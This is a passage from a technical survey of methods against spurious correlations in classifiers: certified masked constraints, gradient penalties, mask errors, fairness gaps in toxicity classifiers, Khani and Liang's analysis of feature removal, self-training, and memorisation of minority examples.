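This explains the poor performance of Avg-Ex on Decoy-MNIST, where its worst-group accuracy was 19.5%. The proof does not cover IBP-Ex, however, and an exact worst-case constraint would not have this weakness. Suppose the irrelevant features have a total weight of $t$ and the core feature a weight of $1-t$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move all the irrelevant features in the same direction, which adds $\kappa t$ to the error however many features share the weight. The expected worst-case loss is

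$$\frac{(1-t)^2}{K}+2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\kappa t(1-t)}{\sqrt K}+\kappa^2t^2,$$

which does not depend on $D$. For $K=10$, it is lowest at $t=0$ once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.40, so the model then ignores the irrelevant features completely.

The problem in deep networks must therefore lie in how well training approximates the worst case. Heo and colleagues attribute it to the maximisation being difficult when there are many irrelevant features. This explanation applies directly to PGD-Ex, whose attack can miss the worst perturbation. IBP computes bounds instead of searching for a perturbation, but these bounds loosen as more inputs vary, which may prevent training from converging at a large $\kappa$.

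The gradients of the trained networks suggest why the combination works. With Grad-Reg, sensitivity to the decoy was tiny, but sensitivity to the digit was also low, and the ratio of decoy sensitivity to digit sensitivity was 0.26. With IBP-Ex, the ratio was only 0.05, but sensitivity to the decoy was almost 3,000 times as high as with Grad-Reg. The combined method had both a low ratio and low sensitivity to the decoy.

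On Decoy-MNIST, the constraint also worked best at an intermediate strength. Worst-group accuracy for PGD-Ex was 13.6% at $\kappa=0.1$, rose to 58.6% at $\kappa=4$ and fell to 42.6% at $\kappa=5$. When Heo and colleagues added Grad-Reg, accuracy was 30.0% at $\kappa=0.1$, at least 91% for every tested value from 1 to 4, and 86.3% at 5. On Plant, accuracy hardly depended on $\kappa$.

### Bounding the gradient over a region

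Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combine the two ideas in a single term. Instead of the gradient at the training point, they penalise the largest gradient anywhere in the masked region around it:

$$\ell\left(f(x),y\right)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\left\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\right\|.$$

They call this objective R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". The earlier score $\sin(\pi x_2/6)$ has zero slope at the training value $x_2=3$ but a slope of 0.26 at $x_2=2$, so R4 penalises it even at $\varepsilon=1$, where a constraint on the output would have little effect.

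If the masked gradient is at most $g$ throughout the region, the output changes by at most $g\varepsilon$ within it, by the mean value theorem. Ghitu and colleagues derive a larger bound by claiming that a small gradient implies a small second derivative. That claim is false in general, since a function can have tiny but rapid ripples. Their conclusion still holds because the argument from the mean value theorem doesn't need that claim.

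Finding the largest gradient exactly is again intractable. Rand-R4 takes the worst of several random samples, Adv-R4 uses an attack, and Cert-R4 computes a guaranteed bound. The bound comes from *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022). A network computes its gradient by working backward through its layers, using only multiplications, additions and simple functions of single numbers. Cert-R4 can therefore pass intervals forward through the network to bound the scores, then backward to bound the gradient. This takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs.

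The result is an interval for each feature's gradient. Cert-R4 penalises the distance from the gradient at $x$ to the farther end of this interval. By itself, this penalty only limits how much the gradient varies. It would not penalise a steep but constant slope, so the gradient at $x$ must also be small.

The table gives worst-group accuracies. Decoy DERM consists of skin images with an added corner patch whose colour reveals the label during training.

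| Method | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7% | 67.5% | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Cert-R4 came first on three of the four datasets. The result is clearest on Decoy-MNIST, where the standard deviation was 0.4 points. On ISIC the standard deviation was 9.2 points, so Cert-R4's small lead over the combined method could easily be due to chance.

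This version of Decoy-MNIST encodes the label in a small corner patch instead of half the image. IBP-Ex alone reached 83.7% here, compared with 47.6% on the version with the larger decoy. This fits the explanation that IBP-Ex performs poorly with many irrelevant features, although the two studies also used different networks.

Ghitu and colleagues give another proof that R4 should work better in this case. For a linear model with $k$ irrelevant features, they bound the length of the irrelevant part of the weight vector by $\sqrt k\,\tau/\varepsilon$ for IBP-Ex and by $\tau$ for R4, where $\tau$ is the largest change that training still allows. The factor $\sqrt k$ arises only because they change one feature at a time in the proof. IBP-Ex lets all the irrelevant features change together, which gives a bound of $\tau/\varepsilon$ for any $k$. The experiments are therefore better evidence for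 R4 than this comparison.

Ghitu and colleagues assess the guarantee by the width of the gradient intervals in the masked region. They do not report certified accuracy either. On Decoy DERM, the width was 2,892 with the combined method and 1.3 with Cert-R4. A network can have a tight bound on the masked region and still make poor use of the core feature. On ISIC, the ordinary gradient penalty gave a far smaller width than Cert-R4, but the resulting network was about equally insensitive to the lesion and the patch, and its worst-group accuracy was only 63.0%.

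Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy likewise dropped quickly on both decoy datasets when they changed the number of layers from the one they had tuned it for, while the gradient intervals stayed narrow. This is probably partly because interval bounds loosen with depth, which makes the same penalty a stronger constraint. Wicker and colleagues observed the effect of a stronger constraint in an experiment on two-dimensional data. As they strengthened a related constraint that covered every feature, the network's curved boundary gradually became a straight line.

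Scaling to larger networks is the main practical limit. Ghitu and colleagues ran Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 on ResNet-18 and the language model BERT, but reported no Cert-R4 results for either. Adv-R4 raised relative core sensitivity on Salient ImageNet from 0.48 to 0.69 with no loss of accuracy, so masked training works on larger networks, but without the guarantee.

### Errors in masks

All of these methods depend on a person or program marking the right features. Ghitu and colleagues tested how much marking errors matter by corrupting the masks on the two decoy datasets. Enlarging the masks lowered worst-group accuracy the most. Shifting them or placing them elsewhere in the image also lowered it, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are larger. Shrinking them had little effect.

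An enlarged mask has the same problem as the uniform constraint, because it includes parts of the core feature. If it covers the stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1, the network must give both digits the same label. A mask that is too small could in principle be just as bad, since any uncovered pixel of the patch still reveals the label. But a cue of a few pixels may be too weak to compete with the digit during training.

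Missing masks mattered less. Cert-R4 kept almost all of its worst-group accuracy on Decoy-MNIST as long as some of the training images had masks, and Ghitu and colleagues conclude that masks on 20% of the images can be enough. They recommend prioritizing the quality of masks over their number. This advice may not hold for natural photographs, because their backgrounds vary much more than the decoy patches do. The patches appear only in the corners, so a few masked examples cover everything the network needs to ignore.

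Exact outlines are expensive to draw, so *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) tests rectangular boxes around the objects, including a setting where only 1% of the images have them. If the mask covers everything outside the box, it still misses some background inside the box. Shrunken masks have a similar error, which was the least harmful type on the decoy datasets.

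Some spurious features have no region to mask. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. Methods that used the outline of the clothing worked best against the square and the background but were less reliable against the tint, which also changes the pixels of the clothing. A masked certificate would not cover the tint either, because it holds the core pixels fixed.

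The same study casts doubt on gradient penalties, which improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points when the cue no longer matched the label. Adding training images that showed only the clothing improved it by up to 4.8 points. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on this test, so both gains are probably somewhat overstated. They did not test certified training or report accuracy by group.

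Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that anyone who knows the spurious feature should remove it from the data instead of penalising its use. They also point out that discouraging a network from using a wrong feature doesn't teach it the right one. In their experiments on small datasets, a gradient penalty rarely did better than ordinary training.

Removing the background is simpler, and certified methods should have to beat that baseline. But a network trained only on images without backgrounds may behave unpredictably on images that have them, so the background may also have to be removed from every new image. Masked training needs masks only for the training set. IBP-Ex and Cert-R4 also improve greatly on gradient penalties on some datasets, which suggests that the objection applies less to constraints over a whole region.

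### Certified word substitution and gaps between groups

In text, replacing words is the counterpart of changing masked pixels. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers with IBP so that their predictions would stay the same when any word in a sentence is replaced by a near-synonym. A text network represents each word as a vector, and IBP propagates bounds that cover the vectors of all allowed replacements. The training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the resulting upper bound on the loss under those replacements.

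This constraint lies between the uniform and masked ones. Every word can change, but only in ways that should preserve the meaning. The basic list of replacements does not include swapping "girl" for "boy". In a second version, Pruksachatkun and colleagues added pairs such as "he" and "she", which explicitly makes gender an irrelevant feature.

They tested both on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Ordinary classifiers often mislabel harmless comments as toxic because the comments mention, for example, gay people. Here, each group consists of the comments that mention a particular gender or sexual orientation.

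For each group $z$, let $f_z$ be the true positive rate, the share of toxic comments in the group that the classifier flags, and let $f_{\text{overall}}$ be the same rate over all groups together. The gap in this rate is $\sum_z|f_z-f_{\text{overall}}|$. The gap in the false positive rate, the share of harmless comments flagged, has the same form, and the equalised-odds gap is the sum of the two. AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, measures overall performance.

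| Training | AUC | True positive gap | False positive gap | Equalised-odds gap | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.957 | 0.311 | 0.197 | 0.508 | 27.0% |
| IBP | 0.913 | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.184 | 93.4% |
| IBP with gender pairs | 0.947 | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.237 | 91.2% |

IBP cut the equalised-odds gap by almost two thirds and lowered AUC by 0.044. Certified accuracy, which the image studies don't report, more than tripled, but this study reports it only for all comments together.

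Adding the gender pairs made the gap wider than under plain IBP. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this is because the pairs leave out sexual orientation and non-binary gender. That could explain why the pairs didn't help, but not why the gap grew. On a second task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies, the pairs did help. The gap in true positive rate between men and women fell from 0.131 to 0.127 with plain IBP and to 0.104 with the pairs. Accuracy fell from 78.7% to 74.3% with plain IBP and to 74.9% with the pairs.

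A smaller gap does not guarantee higher accuracy for the worst group. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic comments about one group and 70% of those about another, equally large group. The overall rate is 80%, and each group's rate differs from it by 0.10, so the gap is $0.10+0.10=0.20$. If a new training method lowers the two rates to 65% and 61%, the gap shrinks to 0.04, but both groups are worse off, with the lower rate down nine points. In the extreme case, a classifier that never flags anything has a gap of zero.

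Something similar may have contributed to the Jigsaw result. With plain IBP, the false positive gap was 0.005, so every group's rate was within half a percentage point of the overall rate. A classifier that flagged very few comments would be likely to have such a small gap. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also selected their training settings partly for small gaps, and they report the gaps without the underlying rates. Worst-group accuracy could therefore have risen or fallen when the gap fell from 0.508 to 0.184.

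## Why ignoring a spurious feature can still lower accuracy for some groups

In the skin-lesion experiments, masked training lowered accuracy on cancer, possibly because the coloured patch was real evidence about the diagnosis. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can lower a group's accuracy even when the feature adds no information beyond the core features. A model with more parameters than training examples can fit those examples in many ways, and the drop in accuracy comes from which fit training selects.

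### Two models that fit the same data

Khani and Liang study linear regression without noise. An input has $d$ core features $z$, which determine both the target $y=\theta^{*\top}z$ and the spurious feature $s=\beta^{*\top}z$. There are fewer training examples than core features, so many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. They assume that training picks the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, as gradient descent does in some overparameterised models.

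They compare a core model, which sees only $z$, with a full model, which also sees $s$ and gives it a weight $w$. The full model solves

$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \|\theta\|_2^2+w^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i^\top\theta+s_iw=y_i\ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

Suppose the true target is $y=2z_1+2z_2$ and the only training input is $z=(1,0)$, with target 2. The core model learns the weights $(2,0)$. It gives $z_2$ no weight because the training input contains no information about it. If $s=z_1+z_2$, then $s=1$ at the training input, so the full model can split the weight between $z_1$ and $s$. It learns the weights $(1,0)$ on $z$ and $w=1$ on $s$, which fit the example with a squared norm of 2, compared with 4 for the core model.

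At the new input $(0,1)$, the true value is 2. The full model predicts 1 because $s=1$ there, and the core model predicts 0. Removing the spurious feature therefore doubles the absolute error from 1 to 2.

If instead $s=z_1-z_2$, the training data are the same, so the full model learns the same weights. But it now predicts $-1$ at $(0,1)$, and removing $s$ reduces the error from 3 to 2.

### Which groups gain and which lose

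Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions that the training inputs span. The core model learns the weights $\Pi\theta^*$, and the full model gives the spurious feature the weight

$$\hat w=\frac{\theta^{*\top}\Pi\beta^*}{1+\beta^{*\top}\Pi\beta^*}.$$

The numerator measures how far the target and the spurious feature agree in the directions seen in training. Both models are exact in those directions, so they can differ only on the unseen part of a new input, $(I-\Pi)z$. Write $m=\theta^{*\top}(I-\Pi)z$ for the part of the target that the core model misses, and $t=\beta^{*\top}(I-\Pi)z$ for the unseen part's contribution to $s$. The full model's prediction differs from the core model's by $\hat wt$. Its squared error on a group therefore exceeds the core model's by

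$$\mathbb E\left[(m-\hat wt)^2\right]-\mathbb E\left[m^2\right]=\hat w^2\,\mathbb E[t^2]-2\hat w\,\mathbb E[mt],$$

with the averages taken over that group. Removal hurts the group exactly when this difference is negative.

Removing $s$ lowers a group's accuracy only if the relation between $s$ and the target in the seen directions also holds for that group in the unseen ones. The full model can then use $s$ to make a useful guess about what the training data left undetermined. If the relation vanishes or reverses in the unseen directions, the guess is harmful and removing $s$ helps. Removal also helps if the guess has the right sign but is more than twice the correct value. In the example with $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$, the full model predicts $\alpha$ at $(0,1)$, so it beats the core model only for $\alpha$ between 0 and 4.

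Removing a spurious feature can help one group and hurt another. Let $\theta^*=(2,2,2)$ and $\beta^*=(1,2,-2)$, with the single training input $(1,0,0)$. The core model has weights $(2,0,0)$, while the full model is equivalent to one with weights $(2,2,-2)$. Removing the spurious feature hurts a group whose inputs vary mainly in $z_2$, which the full model weights correctly, and helps a group whose inputs vary mainly in $z_3$. If $z_2$ and $z_3$ are uncorrelated with mean zero, removal raises the average error when the variance of $z_2$ is more than three times that of $z_3$.

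### Why a balanced dataset does not prevent the loss

A common precaution is to balance the data so that each value of the spurious feature occurs equally often with each label. Khani and Liang show that this doesn't settle whether removal helps or hurts. If the rows of $Z$ are the training inputs, and $S$ and $Y$ list their spurious values and targets, the weight on the spurious feature is

$$\hat w=\frac{S^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Y}{1+S^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}S}.$$

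When the entries of $S$ and $Y$ are $\pm1$, balancing makes $S^\top Y$ zero. But the matrix between $S$ and $Y$ reweights the examples according to the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them.

Suppose four training inputs are at right angles to each other, one for each combination of $s=\pm1$ and $y=\pm1$. If all have length 1, then $\hat w=0$. If the two inputs with $s\ne y$ have length 2 instead, then $\hat w=1.5/3.5$, or about 0.43. Short inputs need larger weights to reach the same target. Since $s$ equals the target on the short inputs, using it reduces the weights they need by more than it increases the weights the long inputs need.

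Suppose a fifth feature is always zero in training, and each unit of it raises $y$ by 1 and changes $s$ by either $+1$ or $-1$. When this feature is 1 and the others are 0, the true value is 1, the core model predicts 0, and the full model predicts 0.43 or $-0.43$. Removing $s$ therefore increases the error if the feature raises $s$ and reduces it if the feature lowers $s$. In both cases, adding a few inputs that both models predict correctly also balances the test set.

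Khani and Liang show that for almost any list of pairs $(s,y)$, some inputs make removing $s$ harmful and others make it helpful, even if the same list describes the training and test sets. The exception is a list in which $y$ is the same multiple of $s$ throughout, where removing $s$ never reduces the error. They prove a similar result for the true weights, so removing $s$ can be harmful even when $s$ and $y$ depend on different core features.

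### Lipstick, digits and toxic comments

Khani and Liang then tested nonlinear networks on two image datasets, using only 1,000 labelled examples for each and averaging over 50 runs. On CelebA, the network predicts whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether they are wearing earrings. In Double-MNIST, each input is a pair of handwritten digits. The target is the left digit, and the spurious feature is the right digit's label, which matches the target in 90% of pairs.

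| Dataset and group | Share of data | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Double-MNIST, all | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Matching digits | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Different digits | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% |

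Removing the spurious feature slightly lowered average accuracy on both datasets, but it raised worst-group accuracy by 26 percentage points on CelebA and 11 on Double-MNIST. The groups that lost accuracy were those where the spurious feature agrees with the label. These results are evidence that removal shifts errors between groups, but not that it harms the worst group.

The core model's input also still contained the cue, because Khani and Liang removed only the attribute they had supplied alongside the image. The earrings remained visible in the photographs, and the right-hand digit remained in the pair. A masked constraint on those pixels would be a stronger intervention and could have larger effects.

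The toxic-comment experiment used logistic regression on word frequencies, with 500 labelled examples. The spurious features were 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese", and the core model received a single placeholder in place of all of them. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but differences between groups of comments mentioning different terms also fell. The largest gap in the share of toxic comments caught shrank from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points, and the largest gap in the share of harmless comments correctly passed shrank from 20.5 to 1.8 points.

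Accuracy changed most on comments containing "gay", rising by 19 points on the harmless ones and falling by 40 points on the toxic ones. The classifier flagged fewer comments of both kinds, but the drop was larger among toxic comments, so it became worse at telling the two apart. Some of this loss is probably not due to the minimum-norm effect. Khani and Liang note that some comments are toxic about one identity but not another, and that the human labels were biased, with "username is gay" marked as toxic.

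If the minimum-norm explanation is right, the loss in accuracy should shrink with more labelled data, because fewer directions remain unseen. On Double-MNIST, the gap between the two models did narrow as the training set grew.

### Robust self-training

Khani and Liang's remedy is robust self-training, which uses unlabelled inputs to transfer the full model's guesses to a model that cannot see $s$:

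1. Train the full model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict labels for a large set of unlabelled inputs, giving it both $z$ and $s$.
3. Train a new model that sees only $z$ on the true labels and these predicted labels together.

In the example with $s=z_1+z_2$, the full model predicts 1 for the input $(0,1)$. The new model must fit both this label and the original example, so it learns the weights $(2,1)$. It makes the same predictions as the full model, but changing $s$ alone no longer affects them. Khani and Liang prove that a model with these properties can be learned this way in general in their linear setting if the unlabelled inputs cover all directions.

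The method also copies harmful guesses. If $s=z_1-z_2$, the new model learns $(2,-1)$ and predicts $-1$ at $(0,1)$, which is worse than the core model's prediction of 0. Matching the full model's average accuracy can therefore mean losing some of the accuracy a minority group gained when the spurious feature was removed.

On Double-MNIST, self-training brought average accuracy back to 92.7%, but accuracy on pairs of different digits fell from the core model's 64.1% to 56.7%. The outcome was better on CelebA, where average accuracy was 83.2% and accuracy on the group with earrings only was 58.7%, almost as high as the core model's. The linear theory does not predict this, since it implies that the self-trained model should match the full model's 33.3% on that group. On toxic comments, self-training recovered about half of the lost average accuracy, bringing it to 89.6%.

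The earlier paper *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) traces part of the loss of accuracy from robustness to perturbations to the same minimum-norm effect, and analyses self-training as a remedy. Suppose $y=2z_1$ and training has so far given $z_1$ and $z_2$ zero weight. Adding the correctly labelled input $(1,1)$, with target 2, gives both features weight 1. This halves the error along $z_1$, but the model now wrongly uses $z_2$, which it previously ignored. A robustness constraint can work like such extra examples, so even a constraint that the true function satisfies can raise the error for some groups.

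Their guarantee for linear regression is that self-training makes the model robust without raising its average error above the ordinary model's, but it doesn't cover each group separately. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, self-training raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, so self-training recovered only part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

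### When another spurious feature takes over

Many datasets have more than one spurious feature. The minimum-norm model spreads weight across the features that agree with the target in training, so removing one increases the weight on the others. Khani and Liang give an example with $\theta^*=(2,2,2)$, $s_1=z_1-3z_2$, $s_2=z_1-3z_3$ and the single training input $(1,0,0)$. The table includes the weights that each model effectively places on $z_2$ and $z_3$ through the spurious features.

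| Spurious features used | Weight on $s_1$ | Weight on $s_2$ | Effective weight on $z_2$ | Effective weight on $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 | −2 | −2 |
| Only $s_1$ | 1 | None | −3 | 0 |
| Neither | None | None | 0 | 0 |

The true weights are both 2. Removing $s_2$ helps groups that vary in $z_3$ but makes the model more sensitive to $s_1$, which hurts groups that vary in $z_2$. Removing both $s_1$ and $s_2$ helps both kinds of group. In the CelebA experiment, accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick was 37.0% when the model was given both hair colour and earrings, and fell to 33.3% without hair colour.

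The effect is larger on UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious features. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the dataset, in which the task is to classify a car as urban or country. The background and an object beside the car each match the label in 95% of training images. Group DRO can use labels for one or both features. The accuracies below follow from the gaps that Li and colleagues report.

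| Training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Using labels for one feature lowers accuracy by about 17 or 18 points on the images where only the other feature is misleading. Accuracy still rises on the images where both features are misleading, which is the group where ERM is least accurate.

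In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains this pattern with a model in which each feature independently points to the right label with some probability. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives a feature that is right with probability $p$ a vote of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training on images in which a spurious feature takes random values sets that feature's vote to zero and leaves the other votes unchanged.

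For example, let the core feature be right 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 80%, so their votes are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. On an image where only the background points to the wrong class, the combined vote of the core feature and the watermark exceeds the background's by 0.64, so the prediction is correct. Once training has removed the watermark's vote, the background's vote exceeds the core feature's by 0.75, and the prediction is wrong. The background's vote is still 2.94, but the watermark no longer offsets it. In Khani and Liang's example, by contrast, the weight on the remaining feature itself grows. The UrbanCars accuracies are compatible with both mechanisms.

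In Alavi's model, accuracy on the worst of all possible groups never falls as training covers more spurious features. Every remaining spurious feature points to the wrong label in that group, so removing one cannot lower its accuracy. Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious feature. Randomising the watermark in training lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background misled. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misled. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8% when training randomised the watermark, to 93.4% when it randomised the background, and to 98.2% when it randomised both.

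Balancing one feature can likewise leave a second one correlated with the label. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, after balancing the colour of added noise against the label. Worst-group accuracy was 83.6% with no other cue, but 55.5% when the position of a green cross was also correlated with the label and they balanced only the colour.

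Similar shifts occur in language models. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for long answers while training a small language model against a learned reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, neither of which happened without the penalty. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one social bias in a language model can have good or bad effects along other dimensions.

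### From removal to certified masked constraints

In the linear setting, Khani and Liang's result carries over exactly to a masked constraint on $s$. If $s$ may change by up to $\kappa$, the worst-case squared error on a training example with error $e$ is $(|e|+\kappa|w|)^2$. This is zero on every example only if the model fits the data perfectly and $w=0$. The core model satisfies both conditions, so for any positive $\kappa$ it is the minimum-norm solution of masked training. Interval bounds are exact for a single linear layer, so certified training gives the same solution. It therefore harms any group that is harmed by removing $s$, and by the same amount.

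A deep network trained for a limited time, with a finite $\kappa$ and loose bounds, usually reduces its reliance on the masked feature without eliminating it. The error formula above also holds for a reduced weight $w$ if the other weights remain the minimum-norm fit. A group's error is then a parabola in $w$ with its minimum at $\mathbb E[mt]/\mathbb E[t^2]$, so partly suppressing the feature can give a group lower error than either keeping it fully or removing it. With $s=z_1+3z_2$ in the first example, the full model predicts 3 at $(0,1)$ and the core model predicts 0, but a model with $w=\tfrac23$ predicts the correct value of 2.

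Alavi's simulations also suggest that fewer of the predicted drops in group accuracy occur when the covered features are only partly removed. When these features were randomised in every training input, 98.4% of the predicted drops occurred, compared with 35% when they were randomised in only half of the inputs.

The assumption that the core features determine $s$ fits some datasets better than others. In Waterbirds, the background depends on the bird's label but not on the bird's other details, so it cannot fill in missing information about an unusual bird. A masked constraint on the background should therefore usually raise accuracy on the minority groups, and any loss of accuracy should occur mainly in the majority groups.

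The risk to worst-group accuracy is greater when a second spurious feature lies outside the mask, and whether a benchmark detects the loss depends on which groups it includes. In Alavi's experiment, randomising the watermark during training raised worst-group accuracy because the test set included images in which both features were misleading. Without those images, worst-group accuracy would have fallen from 91.9% to 86.2%.

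## Memorised minority examples, limits on the network and group weighting

A large network can correctly classify every minority example in its training set without learning the core feature. It uses the spurious feature for the majority and memorises the few exceptions, for instance by an accidental detail in each photograph. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM that reached 100% training accuracy on every Waterbirds group but only 60.0% test accuracy on the worst group. A robustness constraint limits how sharply the output can change with the input, so it might make memorising harder and help the minority groups.

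*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorised examples inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Zeroing up to three channels changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 percentage points on a minority group, but by at most 2.15 points on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if these channels store individual training images. In a similar experiment in *FairDropout* (2025), switching off the neurons most critical to a minority training example raised worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases.

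The first result is weaker than it looks. The network classified only 47.8% of landbirds on water correctly in training, so it had failed to memorise about half of them. The change of 11.96 points is 22 images. Minority examples may also lie closer to the decision boundary, in which case almost any disturbance would flip more of their predictions.

### Why a perfect fit can favour the spurious feature

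In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain memorisation with a linear model. Each input has a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise features. With enough noise features, every training example has a direction almost entirely its own. Adding weight in that direction corrects the score of that example and leaves the others almost unchanged, but it increases the norm of the weight vector. Training to zero loss favours the classifier with the smallest norm, which is the one that needs to memorise least.

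Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 50 of them in minority groups. The spurious feature is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, the core feature is the label plus noise of variance 1, and each example's own direction has length 1. Changing one example's score by $c$ along its own direction then adds $c^2$ to the squared norm. Fitting all labels exactly with the spurious feature requires a squared norm of about 191, nearly all of which comes from correcting the 50 minority examples. Fitting them with the core feature requires about 500, because the noise leaves errors to correct on all 1,000 examples.

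The minimum-norm classifier puts a weight of 0.76 on the spurious feature and 0.16 on the core feature. It fits every training example but classifies only about one in 10,000 new minority examples correctly. A classifier using the core feature alone would get 84% right.

The general proof makes the same comparison. The norm of a classifier that uses the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while the norm of one that uses the core feature grows with the size of the whole training set. If at most one example in 2,001 belongs to a minority group and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A model without noise features, trained with equal weight on each group, can have a worst-group error below one quarter.

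To test this on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues passed the images through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output, and trained a logistic regression on them. For CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet-10. In both cases, they weighted the loss so that each group counted equally.

| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
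|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models with zero training error | 0% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks with zero training error | 0% | Over 60% |

The models that made more training errors on the minority made fewer test errors on it. In simulations, larger models did worse on the minority only if the majority was large enough and the spurious feature informative enough. When the groups were the same size, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error.

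### Why group weights need a limit on the network

Weighting the groups equally did not prevent memorisation in the large models, and a small calculation shows why. Take the linear example again, and let $r$ be the error on one training example before any memorising, $v$ the example's weight in the loss, and $\lambda$ the strength of an $\ell_2$ penalty on the classifier's weights. The best correction $c$ minimises $v(r-c)^2+\lambda c^2$, which leaves a cost of

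$$\frac{v\lambda}{v+\lambda}\,r^2.$$

If $\lambda$ is tiny, this is about $\lambda r^2$ for any $v$, so the group weights have no effect. If $\lambda$ is large, it is close to $vr^2$, and the weights have their full effect. The table shows minority accuracy in the example with equal weights and with a weight of 19 on each minority example, which makes the two groups' total weights equal.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Unweighted, training | Unweighted, test | Weighted, training | Weighted, test |
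|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 99% | 0% | 100% | 7% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 90% | 82% |

With group weights, the strongest penalty lowers minority training accuracy to 90% but raises test accuracy to 82%. Without group weights, the penalty stops the classifier from memorising minority examples but leaves it relying on the spurious feature, so it misclassifies the minority in training as well.

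In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet-50. They raised the $\ell_2$ penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or stopped training after a few passes through the data. The table gives the worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset and limit | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
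| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

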